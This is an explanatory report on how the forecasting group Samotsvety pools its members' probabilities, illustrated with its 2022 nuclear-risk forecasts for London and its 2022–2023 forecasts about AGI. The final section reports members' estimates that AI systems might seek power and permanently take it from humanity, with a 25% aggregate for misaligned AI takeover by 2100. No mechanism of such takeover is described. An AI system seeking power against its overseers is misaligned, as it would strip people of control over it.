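# How Samotsvety Forecasting combines its members' forecasts

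## The team, its procedure and the reasons for averaging odds

Samotsvety Forecasting is a small international group that publishes joint forecasts on nuclear war, artificial intelligence and other possible catastrophes. Its members answer precisely worded questions with probabilities, which they score after resolution, when events settle the answer. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started as a team of three in an online tournament and took their name from a Soviet band. The members seldom agree on a probability, so their joint forecast depends on how they combine their individual probabilities into one, called the aggregate. They usually take the geometric mean of odds, which is much more sensitive to very small probabilities than the ordinary average.

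The tournament was CSET-Foretell, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER and then to the research organisation RAND, which has since closed it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive ranks 3,433 forecasters over seven seasons by relative Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines a Brier score as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the relative score compares a forecaster with the crowd and adds up over questions, so a score below zero means the forecaster did better than the crowd.

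On that measure Samotsvety came first in 2020 with −0.912, against −0.062 for the second team. It won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the second team and −0.267 for the platform's own "Pro Forecasters". An older version of Samotsvety's record lists −2.43 against −1.039 for 2021, which is probably the source of the often-repeated claim that the team was "around twice as good" as its nearest rival. Neither pair of 2021 figures supports that ratio, because the score is cumulative and a good team that answers more questions gets a more negative total without being more accurate on each.

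Forecasters can also rank high on a leaderboard through luck. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes how its author did well on a set of a dozen questions. On many of them he had said something like 20% while the crowd said 40%, and none of the events happened. Even if the crowd was right, he would beat it on each such question six times in ten, because his squared error is 0.04 against the crowd's 0.16 when the event doesn't happen. He scores worse only if it does. Luck is a poor explanation for Samotsvety's results, because the team has had two winning seasons and its members hold the top four places in the platform's all-time ranking. But this record comes from ordinary questions about technology and world affairs. It is much weaker evidence about one-in-a-million risks, where even an excellent forecaster gets almost no feedback.

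Samotsvety's track-record page gives no admission rule, but its details about the group's 16 forecasters suggest what the group looks for. Twelve have a Brier score from Good Judgment Open, another public platform, and all of them beat the median there, with errors between 63% and 82% of the median forecaster's. Eight are Superforecasters, a title that the company Good Judgment gives to its most accurate participants. Subject knowledge can also count. Alex Lyzhov, a machine-learning researcher, takes part mainly in the AI forecasts because of his expertise.

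### From a question to a number

The fullest public account of the procedure is the write-up by Samotsvety (2022) of a forecast made after Russia invaded Ukraine. The group was worried about whether people should leave major cities, and turned this into a question with a definite answer: what is the risk of dying in the next month from a nuclear explosion in London? The question would resolve as 0 if no bomb fell, and otherwise as the share of people in London killed, reduced to account for the share of reasonable people who would have left on seeing the warning signs.

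The team then used a conditional chain, in which each step assumes the one before it and the forecaster multiplies the probabilities. The steps were nuclear war between NATO and Russia, a strike on central London given such a war, failure to get out beforehand, and death given a strike. Some forecasters wanted to split the second step further, and others preferred to start with a direct military clash between Russia and NATO and then ask about nuclear weapons. Between 6 and 10 March, eight people gave their probabilities, five of them from Samotsvety and three invited for their own good track records. Sempere and Lifland also published their own rough models, so readers can change an assumption and see how the result changes.

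The group then pooled the forecasts. It commissioned a check from Clay Graubard, who had been following the war more closely, and received a review from a nuclear expert. Daniel Filan also wrote up his own analysis, but the aggregate included his forecast, so his analysis was not a fully independent check.

Discussion is the hardest step to place in this sequence. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* quotes an account by INFER that describes the three founders meeting regularly to go over questions from different angles. The journalist Dylan Matthews sat in on one of the group's Saturday meetings for a profile in Vox. *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it’s about the future*, in (Roughly) Daily, reproduces the profile's opening scene. The question was whether China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030. Everyone answered in a chat: Chinmay Ingalagavi said 8% and Sempere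 agreed, Greg Justice said 17%, Lisa Murillo 15–20%, and a member who asked for anonymity 24%. Matthews's own forecast was 5%, which he felt was embarrassingly low.

So the members could read one another's numbers as they came in. The scene does not show whether they had already discussed the question or whether they revised their numbers afterwards, and the London write-up does not record the order either. The order matters for the arithmetic that follows because five people who have just discussed a question may bring closer to two independent readings of the evidence than five.

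### The geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen: for a probability p, o = p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25. To pool n forecasts, multiply their odds and take the nth root,

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

then turn the result back into a probability with G/(1 + G). Averaging the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing.

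If three forecasters say 1%, 1% and 60%, their odds are 0.0101, 0.0101 and 1.5. The cube root of the product of these odds is about 0.0535, which converts to a probability of 5.1%. The arithmetic mean of the three probabilities is 20.7%, and the median, or middle forecast, is 1%.

The gap is usually much smaller. Pooling the five Taiwan forecasts, with 17.5% used for Murillo's range, gives 13.8% by the geometric mean of odds, 14.9% by the arithmetic mean and 17% by the median. These differences would change hardly any decision. Jaime Sevilla, whose case for the rule the group cites, simulated pools of ten forecasts and found that the two means typically differ by at most 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%. When they range from 0.7% to 99.2%, the difference can reach 18 points. The choice of method therefore matters for Samotsvety's best-known questions,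 which concern rare disasters.

### Sevilla's case

Part of the argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it is consistent. If it gives 5.1% for an event, it gives 94.9% for the event not happening. Taking the geometric mean of the raw probabilities instead gives 3.9% for the event and 73.2% for its absence for the three forecasters above, which leaves 23% unaccounted for. This is a good reason to convert to odds before taking a geometric mean, but not to prefer the result to the arithmetic mean or the median, which are also consistent, as Sevilla points out.

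One property that does separate them is called external Bayesianity. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their odds by a factor that reflects the strength of new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that some piece of news doubles the odds. One could update each forecast and then pool, or pool first and update the aggregate, and it would be strange if the order mattered. The order doesn't matter with the geometric mean of odds, because doubling every forecaster's odds doubles G. The aggregate of the three forecasts goes from 5.1% to 9.7% either way. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 26.3% and pooling first gives 34.3%. The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that only geometric averages of odds, weighted or not, have this property.

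One critic replied that the property is undesirable. If one expert expected the news and another did not, the news is evidence about whose forecasts to trust, so the first expert should get more weight. A rule that keeps the weights equal ignores that evidence. This seems right, but it is an argument for weighting forecasters and doesn't help someone who has no basis for choosing weights. Sevilla relied less on this property than on the data.

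He also thought that the arithmetic mean discards information from confident forecasters. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it is still about 5% if the insider says 0.01% instead. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. The example relies on the strong assumption that the extreme forecaster is the knowledgeable one, and much of the disagreement about the rule is over how often that is true.

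### How it did on real questions

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested pooling methods on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, but some more elaborate methods beat it. After Sevilla published his argument, a commenter, Simon M, compared pooling methods on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Lower scores are better in every column, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

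| Pooling rule | Brier score, newer forecasts weighted more | Log loss, same weighting | Brier score, no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean of raw probabilities, the inconsistent rule described earlier, scored best. Simon M explained that Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that things would happen, and this rule pulls every answer down. Sevilla checked this by turning each question into its negative, and the rule's advantage became a disadvantage. When he later reran the original comparison, the advantage had disappeared. Metaculus's own algorithm scored 0.110 on 722 of the questions, better than any of the simple rules.

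As the right-hand column shows, an arithmetic mean that favours newer forecasts (0.122) beats a geometric mean of odds that does not (0.130), so the choice and weighting of forecasts made more difference than the formula. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found a similar pattern when it compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points a question against the professionals, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Although this result comes from bots rather than people, it suggests that the choice of members may affect the accuracy of a group like Samotsvety more than the type of mean it uses.

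None of these tests quite fits Samotsvety's situation, because none covers a handful of people pooling probabilities far below 1%. The typical Metaculus question in the comparison had 78 forecasters, and nine in ten questions had at least 34. The closest match in size is a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. The geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean did about equally well in that experiment, but its probabilities all lay between 5% and 95%, where the two methods give similar answers anyway.

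### When one forecast is close to zero

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the most serious objection in the discussion of Sevilla's argument. In his example, one chooses between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability, which one expert puts at 10% and another at 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean, so one should take it, but only about 5 using the geometric mean of odds, so one should not. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean drops so far that the gamble would be a bad choice even with a prize a thousand times larger. If the second expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever anyone else thinks. Ord found this crazy, given that one of the two experts still sees a 10% chance.

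Sempere answered that competent forecasters would almost never end up so far apart unless one of them had seen how the coin landed or something had gone badly wrong. He would take the low number very seriously if the forecaster who gave it were willing to bet heavily at those odds. He granted that the arithmetic mean could be safer with experts picked at random, since any of them might be catastrophically mistaken. Ord replied that scientists do publish numbers like one in a trillion straight from a model, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. The rule therefore depends on forecasters allowing for their own mistakes before they report a number. Samotsvety can reasonably expect its members to do this, but it can't verify that they do it for probabilities as low as one in a million.

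Another of Ord's examples counts against every kind of average. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one card each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and privately report the chance that C will win, and both say 50%. Either would have said 0% if he held the king, so C must have it and the true answer is 100%, but any mean or median of the two forecasts is 50%. No formula that uses only the probabilities can be right in general; one also has to assume something about what each forecaster knows and how their knowledge fits together.

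Sevilla accepted the general point but thought the card game unusual, since the example would no longer work if C's own forecast were added. He later borrowed a condition from the computer scientist Eric Neyman, which roughly requires each extra forecast to add less information than the last. The card game violates this condition because neither report settles anything until it is combined with the other. Sevilla thought that ordinary forecasting usually satisfies it. That is plausible for people who mostly read the same news, but it is a judgement about the forecasters that no one can make from their forecasts alone.

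Sevilla came to recommend exceptions. If the numbers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he would use the arithmetic mean, weighting each model by its chance of being the right one. Ord's gamble looks most persuasive as a case of this kind, where one expert's whole picture is correct and the other's is not. If some forecasts are outliers from badly calibrated forecasters, whose probabilities don't match how often things happen, Sevilla would leave them out and take the geometric mean of the rest, or use the median if he couldn't exclude them.

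Samotsvety's version of that last precaution is trimming, which means dropping the highest and the lowest forecast on a question before pooling the rest. It is cruder than Sevilla's advice because it removes the two end forecasts whether or not the people who made them are well calibrated. With three forecasters it leaves only the median, so 1%, 1% and 60% become 1%. With eight it leaves six, and the group used it for the London forecast because the outliers were so extreme.

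### Extremizing, and the method the group turned down

Trimming removes extreme forecasts, while extremizing makes the aggregate more extreme by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is cautious because of it, so a group that pooled its evidence would be more confident than its average member. Satopää and colleagues got their best results this way. On Metaculus, a power of 2.5 gave a worse log loss than no extremizing, but when Sevilla tried 1.5, it did best. Simon M objected that one can nearly always find a power that would have improved past forecasts. Metaculus users were underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a correction fitted to the early years might make later forecasts worse. He also thought extremizing made less sense when forecasters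 can see each other's forecasts, as Samotsvety's members could in their chat.

Sevilla then chose the power using a theoretical result by Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, which he considered a principled approach. Their method pushes the aggregate away from a starting probability, which need not be 50%. Sevilla used 36%, the historical rate at which Metaculus questions resolve "yes". On 899 questions, the method had a log loss of 0.340, compared with 0.370 for the plain geometric mean of odds. He admitted that this made the method look slightly better than it should, because he had taken the 36% from the same questions he was scoring.

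For rare events, the starting probability can matter more than the forecasts do. With a power of 1.5, the three forecasters' 5.1% becomes 1.2% if it is pushed away from 50%, but 11% if it is pushed away from 1%. Someone forecasting a nuclear strike would have to decide which starting probability is appropriate without a run of past strikes to fit the method to.

This is probably the more complex method that Samotsvety declined to use in March 2022. The members wrote that they did not yet fully understand it and that it carried more risk of overfitting, which means fitting old data so closely that a method does worse on new questions. Some of them found it more elegant to pool each person's deviation from the base rate, the frequency of similar past events, but that approach had also been tested less. They stayed with the plain geometric mean of odds and trimmed it.

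## The nuclear war forecasts of 2022: what dropping the extremes does

In March 2022 Samotsvety estimated that a person in London had a 24-micromort risk of dying in a nuclear explosion within the next month. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Without dropping the extreme forecasts, the estimate would have been 3.1 micromorts, so trimming made it almost eight times larger. In October the group made a similar forecast and published its members' individual answers, so readers can check how trimming could have an effect that large.

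### March: 24 micromorts or 3.1

The group pooled the forecasts at each step of its conditional chain and multiplied the results:

0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%

These are, in order, the chances of a NATO–Russia nuclear war, a strike on central London, failing to leave before the strike, and dying in it. A person with 50 years left to live has about 438,000 hours, so a 24-in-a-million risk of death means losing about 10 of them on average. The group did not recommend moving out, because it thought the lost work and hassle would outweigh the loss of those hours.

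The group decided to trim because of two outliers, 0.0001 micromorts (one chance in ten billion) and 112.5 micromorts. The high forecast is less than five times the trimmed aggregate, while the low one is 240,000 times smaller. Because a geometric mean depends on ratios, the low forecast shifts it much more.

In the comments under Samotsvety's March post, a reader asked why the group's untrimmed forecast gave only a 0.034% chance of nuclear war in the coming month, which the reader thought was about right for an ordinary month but too low for this one. A member replied that one forecaster had given a very low probability for the first step, and that this was one reason to prefer the trimmed figure of 0.067%. The first step therefore accounts for a factor of two, and the later steps account for the remaining factor of about four.

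Sempere initially gave only a 5% chance that a NATO–Russia nuclear war would reach London, partly because he thought a missile might be intercepted. He raised his forecast to 8–10% after a commenter told him that London had no missile shield to speak of. Neither the mistake nor the correction affected the group's estimate of 24 micromorts, because trimming had already removed his answer, which was the lowest on that step.

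Lifland raised a different problem in the same discussion. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that the estimate was ten times too low and a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Another participant pointed out that if X is the published risk, the average over those possibilities is 0.75X + 0.2 × 10X + 0.05 × 100X, or 7.75X. Lifland decided that he had been underconfident and cut the two chances to about 10% and 0.5%, which he thought would still roughly double the estimate. Someone deciding whether to leave London should care about this average, since a small chance of a much larger risk adds to the expected hours lost. A trimmed geometric mean is closer to a best guess, which in this case was lower than the average.

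### Scoblic's estimate

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear weapons researcher at the think tank New America, had worked on the New START arms treaty as a Senate staffer. He reviewed the forecast and estimated 0.037%, or 370 micromorts, about 15 times the group's figure.

He started the chain one step earlier, because conventional fighting between NATO and Russia would almost certainly come before nuclear war and would warn Londoners. He put the chance of a conventional war killing at least 100 troops within a year at 5%, and the chance of such a war turning nuclear at 25%. Multiplied, these give 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month, not far from the group's 0.067%. He also accepted 78% for the share of people killed. Most of the gap between his estimate and the group's comes from the two steps in between. He put the chance of a strike on London at 65% instead of 18%, and the chance of failing to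 get out at 70% instead of 25%.

Scoblic was most troubled by the 18%, which implies an 82% chance that London escapes after NATO and Russia have begun using nuclear weapons on each other. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun, and he saw no basis for such a confident answer. London also has the kind of political and military command centres that Russian doctrine treats as targets. He thought 50% would be reasonable, and his own estimate was somewhat higher.

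Yagudin and Sempere replied that being uncertain does not mean saying 50%. If the possible outcomes are a one-off accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and a war that reaches cities like London, someone who knows nothing more would give each 25%. Fear of a retaliatory strike on Moscow should make the last one less likely. Scoblic answered that one could also split containment into one battlefield, one region of Ukraine, the whole country and so on, and make the chance for London as small as one liked. He was right, but the same objection applies to 50%, which comes from dividing the future into two outcomes. Neither side had much evidence on this step.

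The disagreement over the evacuation step was partly a misunderstanding. Scoblic pictured people trying to leave on crowded roads after nuclear war had broken out on the Continent, while the group meant readers who would leave at earlier warning signs. Scoblic agreed that such people would have a better chance, but he doubted that many would stay away for months.

### Pooling Rodríguez's three estimates

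The two sides also disagreed about how likely a nuclear war between the US and Russia was before the invasion. Both referred to the 0.38% a year that Luisa Rodríguez had calculated for Rethink Priorities (2019). This is the arithmetic mean of three estimates: 0.9% from a model of accidental war based on past near misses, 0.24% from a survey of 50 national security experts, and 0.01% from Superforecasters. Yagudin and Sempere said that best practice was to use the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.13%, and that starting from a lower baseline should lead to a lower final estimate. Scoblic accepted that this would lower his estimate a bit.

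Rodríguez wrote in a footnote that formal Bayesian updating would be better than the simple average, and that she had lacked the time for it. But the case for the geometric mean is weaker here than when several forecasters answer one question, because her three numbers measure different things. The model covers only accidental war. The experts were looking 20 years ahead. The Superforecasters' number is the product of a 1% chance of a fatal nuclear attack by a state somewhere before 2021 and a 3% chance that such an attack would kill someone in Russia, converted to a yearly rate. This number also strongly affects the geometric mean. If it had been 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.38%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.06%.

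The evacuation step and the pooling of Rodríguez's numbers don't together explain the tenfold gap, although Yagudin and Sempere thought they did. Putting the group's 25% chance of failing to leave into Scoblic's chain lowers his estimate from 370 to about 132 micromorts, slightly above the group's highest individual forecast. His chain doesn't use Rodríguez's estimates, since he derived his 1.25% a year from the chance of a conventional war. He had used her figure only for the risk before the invasion, which he would have raised to 0.65% a year. Most of the remaining gap comes from the disagreement over London, which no pooling rule can settle.

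The October post then misreported his forecast. It listed his probability of a nuclear exchange within a month as 5%, and therefore his probability of a strike on London as 3.2%. The 5% was his probability of a conventional war within a year. His own numbers imply about a 0.07% chance per month of a strike on London, nearly 50 times lower.

### October: the individual forecasts

Samotsvety (2022) asked seven forecasters, four of whom had taken part in March, about a new chain of events: Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within the following month, and a nuclear weapon hitting London within a month of that. As a check, the forecasters also gave a direct probability that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October.

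The post lists the answers without names, but the lists seem to keep the same order. A commenter who compared each person's answers across questions got exactly the ratios that this order produces, and the members who replied did not object. Assuming the order is the same, the seven forecasters, here called A to G, answered as follows. An asterisk marks the forecasts that trimming removes.

| | Russia uses a weapon | War spreads | Weapon hits London | Product of the three | London, asked directly |
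|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27%* | 15% | 40% | 1.6% | 1%* |
| B | 4% | 9% | 15% | 0.054% | 0.056% |
| C | 2% | 0.13% | 99.85%* | 0.0026% | 0.125% |
| D | 0.1%* | 0.001%* | 5% | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 100 million* |
| E | 9% | 1% | 2% | 0.0018% | 0.014% |
| F | 8% | 30%* | 0.2%* | 0.0048% | 0.12% |
| G | 7% | 5% | 50% | 0.18% | 0.1% |

The next table compares four ways of pooling these answers. The trimmed column comes from Samotsvety, and the others were calculated for this report from the published forecasts.

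| | Trimmed | Untrimmed | Median | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a weapon | 5.3% | 4.0% | 7% | 8.2% |
| War spreads | 2.5% | 1.2% | 5% | 8.6% |
| Weapon hits London | 14% | 22% | 15% | 30% |
| Product of the three | 0.019% | 0.011% | 0.053% | 0.21% |
| London, asked directly | 0.066% | 0.020% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

The post loosely describes the method as the geometric mean "of the samples", but the published figures match the geometric mean of odds. For example, for a strike on London within a year of the war spreading, dropping the extremes and taking the geometric mean of the raw probabilities would give 21%, while doing the same with the odds gives the published 23%.

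Trimming usually raised the result, but it lowered the chance of a strike on London from 22% to 14%. With seven forecasters, the relation between the two aggregates is

G = (T⁵ × L × H)^(1/7),

where T is the trimmed aggregate in odds, L and H are the lowest and highest odds, and G is the untrimmed aggregate. Trimming therefore raises the result whenever L × H is smaller than T². On the direct question, A's 1% was about 15 times the trimmed aggregate, but D's one in 100 million was about 66,000 times smaller than it, so removing both raised the answer from 0.020% to 0.066%. Removing D's forecast alone would have raised it to 0.10%. On the last step of the chain the high forecast was the more extreme one. C's 99.85% means odds of 666 to 1, about 4,000 times the trimmed aggregate, while F's 0.2% was only about 80 times below it.

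The choice of rule matters more once the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. The arithmetic mean gives a chance of Russian nuclear use twice as high as the untrimmed geometric mean of odds does, but its figure for the whole chain is 19 times higher.

A much larger crowd gave a similar forecast for the first step. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022), 129 forecasters put the chance at 7.71% for the month from 6 October. That question also counted nuclear tests, so we would expect a somewhat higher number than Samotsvety's 5.3%. Russia neither tested nor used a nuclear weapon. When a single question resolves "no", the lowest forecast always scores best, so we can learn almost nothing from this outcome about which pooling rule was right.

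### What gets lost between the steps

The group dropped the extreme forecasts at each step separately, which removed A and D from the first step, D and F from the second, and C and F from the third. Only the forecasts of B, E and G count at every step.

Dropping the extremes can separate one forecaster's related answers. C gave the war a 0.13% chance of spreading and, if it did spread, a 99.85% chance of a strike on London. Trimming kept the first number and removed the second, so C's forecasts lower the result at the second step without raising it at the third. F took the opposite view, with a 30% chance of the war spreading and very little chance of it reaching London, and trimming removed both forecasts.

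One alternative is to multiply each forecaster's probabilities together first and then drop the highest and lowest products. This removes A and D and gives about 0.012%, compared with the published 0.019%. Without dropping any forecasts, multiplying first gives 0.004% and pooling first gives 0.011%. These two results differ mostly because C's 99.85% converts to very high odds on its own, but not after it is multiplied by two small probabilities.

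The commenter who compared the answers ran three checks: whether a forecast's odds differed from the next closest forecast's by a factor of more than 100, whether a person's risk for one month was plausible given their risk for a year, and whether the chain agreed with the direct answer. Only three of the seven forecasters passed all three, and he concluded that the pooling was mainly filtering out careless answers.

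C failed every check, with a direct answer 48 times the product of the chain. A simple explanation is that C saw a constant risk of all-out nuclear war that events in Ukraine barely affected. C gave a 0.125% chance of London being hit in October if Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, almost the same as the unconditional 0.1251%. C's 0.13% for the war spreading within a month is also close to a twelfth of the 1.51% given for a year. One unnamed forecaster expressed this view, writing that most of the risk came from false alarms and accidental launches. C may have been wrong, but these answers are consistent with each other.

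The three forecasters who passed were, in the order of the lists, A, B and G. The commenter took some comfort that the aggregates generally fell within their range. But the published figure for the whole chain, 0.019%, is lower than any of their three products. Pooling those products gives about 0.25%. With the last two steps from March, that implies an average loss of about nine days of life for a Londoner, compared with 16 hours for the published figure. Three people are too few to rely on, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong, but the difference is large enough to change someone's decision about leaving.

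### The threefold gap and the missing forecast

When asked directly, the forecasters gave London a 0.066% chance of being hit in October, more than three times the 0.019% from the chain. Sempere thought the chain should have given the higher number, because it allows a month for each step and so covers up to three months. The direct question also covers nuclear strikes that don't follow Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, but the group put the chance of London being hit that way at only 0.006%. Adding this to the chain's estimate gives about 0.025%.

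Sempere considered a threefold difference fairly normal for probabilities below 1% and gave more weight to the chain. Another member had expected the two estimates to differ, because people have little feel for such small probabilities unless they break them into steps. That is a reasonable argument for using the chain, but the chain relies on multiplying several uncertain steps. One forecaster felt able to model the present situation but saw everything after a first nuclear strike, which includes two of the three steps, as uncharted territory.

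A reader commenting on Samotsvety (2022) couldn't reproduce some of the aggregates in the first version of the post because the calculation had left out the last estimate. The group corrected its figures on 4 October and noted how sensitive they were to each forecaster. Recalculating the chain gives 0.064% when leaving out only D and 0.010% when leaving out only G. Removing D has this much effect even though trimming already drops D's first two answers, because trimming then drops the next-lowest answers instead. The group planned to add more forecasters. Sempere asked a few over the following weeks, and their forecasts were lower, but he thought pooling forecasts made at different times was less meaningful.

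This sensitivity also bears on an argument within the group. Its estimate for London had gone from 0.012% a month in March to 0.019%, and Sempere worried that his forecasts had moved too much. Because a good forecast should already allow for what might happen later, he took his large update as a sign that the group should give probabilities closer to 50%. Others answered that the March forecast had covered only one month, and that events might have taken one of the worst 10–20% of possible courses. The change in the group's estimate cannot settle the argument, because it is smaller than the difference between the results of two ways of asking the same people in October, and because three of the seven forecasters were new.

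### Whether to drop the outliers

D's forecast is the best case for trimming. D gave London a one in 100 million chance of being hit in a given month, which amounts to one strike in about eight million years, during a war in which a nuclear power was making threats. Nobody can know that the risk is that low, and without trimming this one answer would have cut the direct estimate by more than two thirds. The group was also working fast, in a style one member compared to that of an emergency response team, and this led to some careless answers. Sempere thought that removing the extremes filtered out the least accurate forecasts well, though he found it hard to say why.

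But trimming removes a high forecast for every low one, whether or not either is flawed. A's 27% for Russian nuclear use within a month was the highest answer, but it was not absurd. A former senior US official had told Sempere there was a 20% chance of Russian use by the end of the year. Sempere thought this too high and later regretted not deferring to it more. Dropping two of seven forecasts also discards a lot of information when the group has chosen its forecasters for their accuracy. One member recalled being glad he had given 10–20% to an event that the crowd put near zero, though similar forecasts of his had also been badly wrong.

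The commenter suggested asking the forecasters with outlying answers whether they stood by those answers and why. A member agreed that the group should have checked for inconsistencies and discussed them before publishing. Doing so would have taken longer than trimming, but it could have corrected a mistake, given D a chance to reconsider and kept C's view of accidental war intact.

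## The AI forecasts of 2022 and 2023: discussion, disagreement and questions that cannot be scored in time

Samotsvety spent more time on its forecasts about artificial intelligence than on its nuclear ones. Over several weekly meetings, the members went section by section through *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith uses a conditional chain like the group's own to estimate the chance that people will build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and permanently take it from humanity. Some members only skimmed the report or watched a talk about it, and about five had some expertise in AI. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance by 2070, and many gave it 10% or more.

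In September 2022 Lifland sent the members a survey with five questions, three of them at the request of a charity, the FTX Foundation. Eleven people answered, which matches the ten forecasters Samotsvety thanks besides Lifland, though a reader later gave the number as 13. Lifland trimmed the answers to each question and pooled the remaining nine in the usual way. He also separately pooled the answers of the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat.

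| | Aggregate | The five | Range | Aggregate with the extremes put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% | 27% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% | 84% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% | 42% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% | 32% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% | 72% |

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Transformative AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The foundation defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would. The first two questions assume that no other catastrophe comes first.

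The last column is calculated from the published aggregates and ranges. Trimming made little difference here because the high and low answers were about equally extreme. A probability of 3% is odds of about 1 to 32, and 91.5% is about 11 to 1, so the two largely cancel out. Nobody answered one in 100 million, as one forecaster did about London a month later.

Forecasts of 3% and 91.5% reflect very different views of the future, and the group published no reasons for them because its members were short of time. Lifland thought wide ranges were normal for such hard questions and said a narrow one might have made him worry that people were copying each other. His own estimate for takeover was 35%, and he could imagine it ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

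### What the five newcomers can show

Lifland separated out the five to address the worry that the group's estimate came from a shared ideology. They put the chance of takeover at 14%, well below the group's 25%. If trimming hardly changed the result for the five, the other six must have averaged roughly 40%. The two sets disagreed mainly about how dangerous AI would be. The five thought transformative AI and AGI slightly more likely this century than the whole group did, though they gave AGI within 20 years a 26% chance, compared with the group's 32%.

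The comparison doesn't show which set was closer to the truth. The six may have given higher numbers because they had thought about the subject for longer, or because people who already fear AI tend to join the movement. The sample is also tiny, and Lifland seems to have trimmed the five answers too, which would leave three.

The five had taken part in the same discussions as the rest of the group, and several had become more involved in effective altruism since joining, so they were not an outside check either. Measuring how much Carlsmith's report changed their views would require their answers from before the first meeting, and Samotsvety has not published any.

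Members also discussed a less obvious selection effect. People who find the idea of an AI takeover absurd usually work on something else, so nobody spends years building the best case against it. A forecaster could then weigh all the available arguments fairly and still end up too worried. Pooling doesn't correct this error, because if one-sided reading doubles every forecaster's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds.

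### January 2023: eight forecasts that mostly agree

The research organisation Epoch AI asked for an update on AGI, and Samotsvety's members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss it. Samotsvety (2023) published eight forecasters' answers without trimming them, so readers can compare the pooling rules directly.

| AGI by | Lowest and highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean of odds, trimmed | Median |
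|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20–40% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 30.4% | 30.5% |
| 2050 | 44–75% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 2100 | 67–93% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 80.0% |

For 2030, the group reported an arithmetic mean of 31% and a geometric mean of odds of 30%, but the two differ by only half a percentage point before rounding. This fits Sevilla's finding that the choice of averaging method makes little difference when no forecast is near 0% or 100%.

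Epoch AI's reanalysis of the same answers mattered more. It fitted a curve to each person's forecast, pooled the curves by the geometric mean of odds, and got 28%, 60% and 89% for the three dates. The increase from 82% to 89% for 2100 probably comes from using curves that eventually rise to 100%. Two of the forecasters had said AGI might never arrive, because some other catastrophe could prevent it. Epoch AI's staff still trusted Samotsvety's forecast most among the five judgment-based forecasts they reviewed, giving it a weight of 0.40. Metaculus came second with 0.23.

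Samotsvety also published "confidence intervals" that are easy to misread. They are the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the members' answers, so they measure how much the members disagreed. If all eight had given the same forecast, the intervals would have had zero width, even though the members would have known no more about AI.

For the year by which AGI is 50% likely, the 95% interval runs from 2024 to 2059. The same people gave AGI a 37% chance of not arriving by 2050, so the interval does not mean that AGI is 95% likely to arrive between those years. For the year by which AGI is 90% likely, the interval runs from 2008, 15 years before the forecast, to 2320. This calculation also leaves out the two members who thought the probability of AGI might never reach 90%. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median answer is 2225, compared with the printed mean of 2164.

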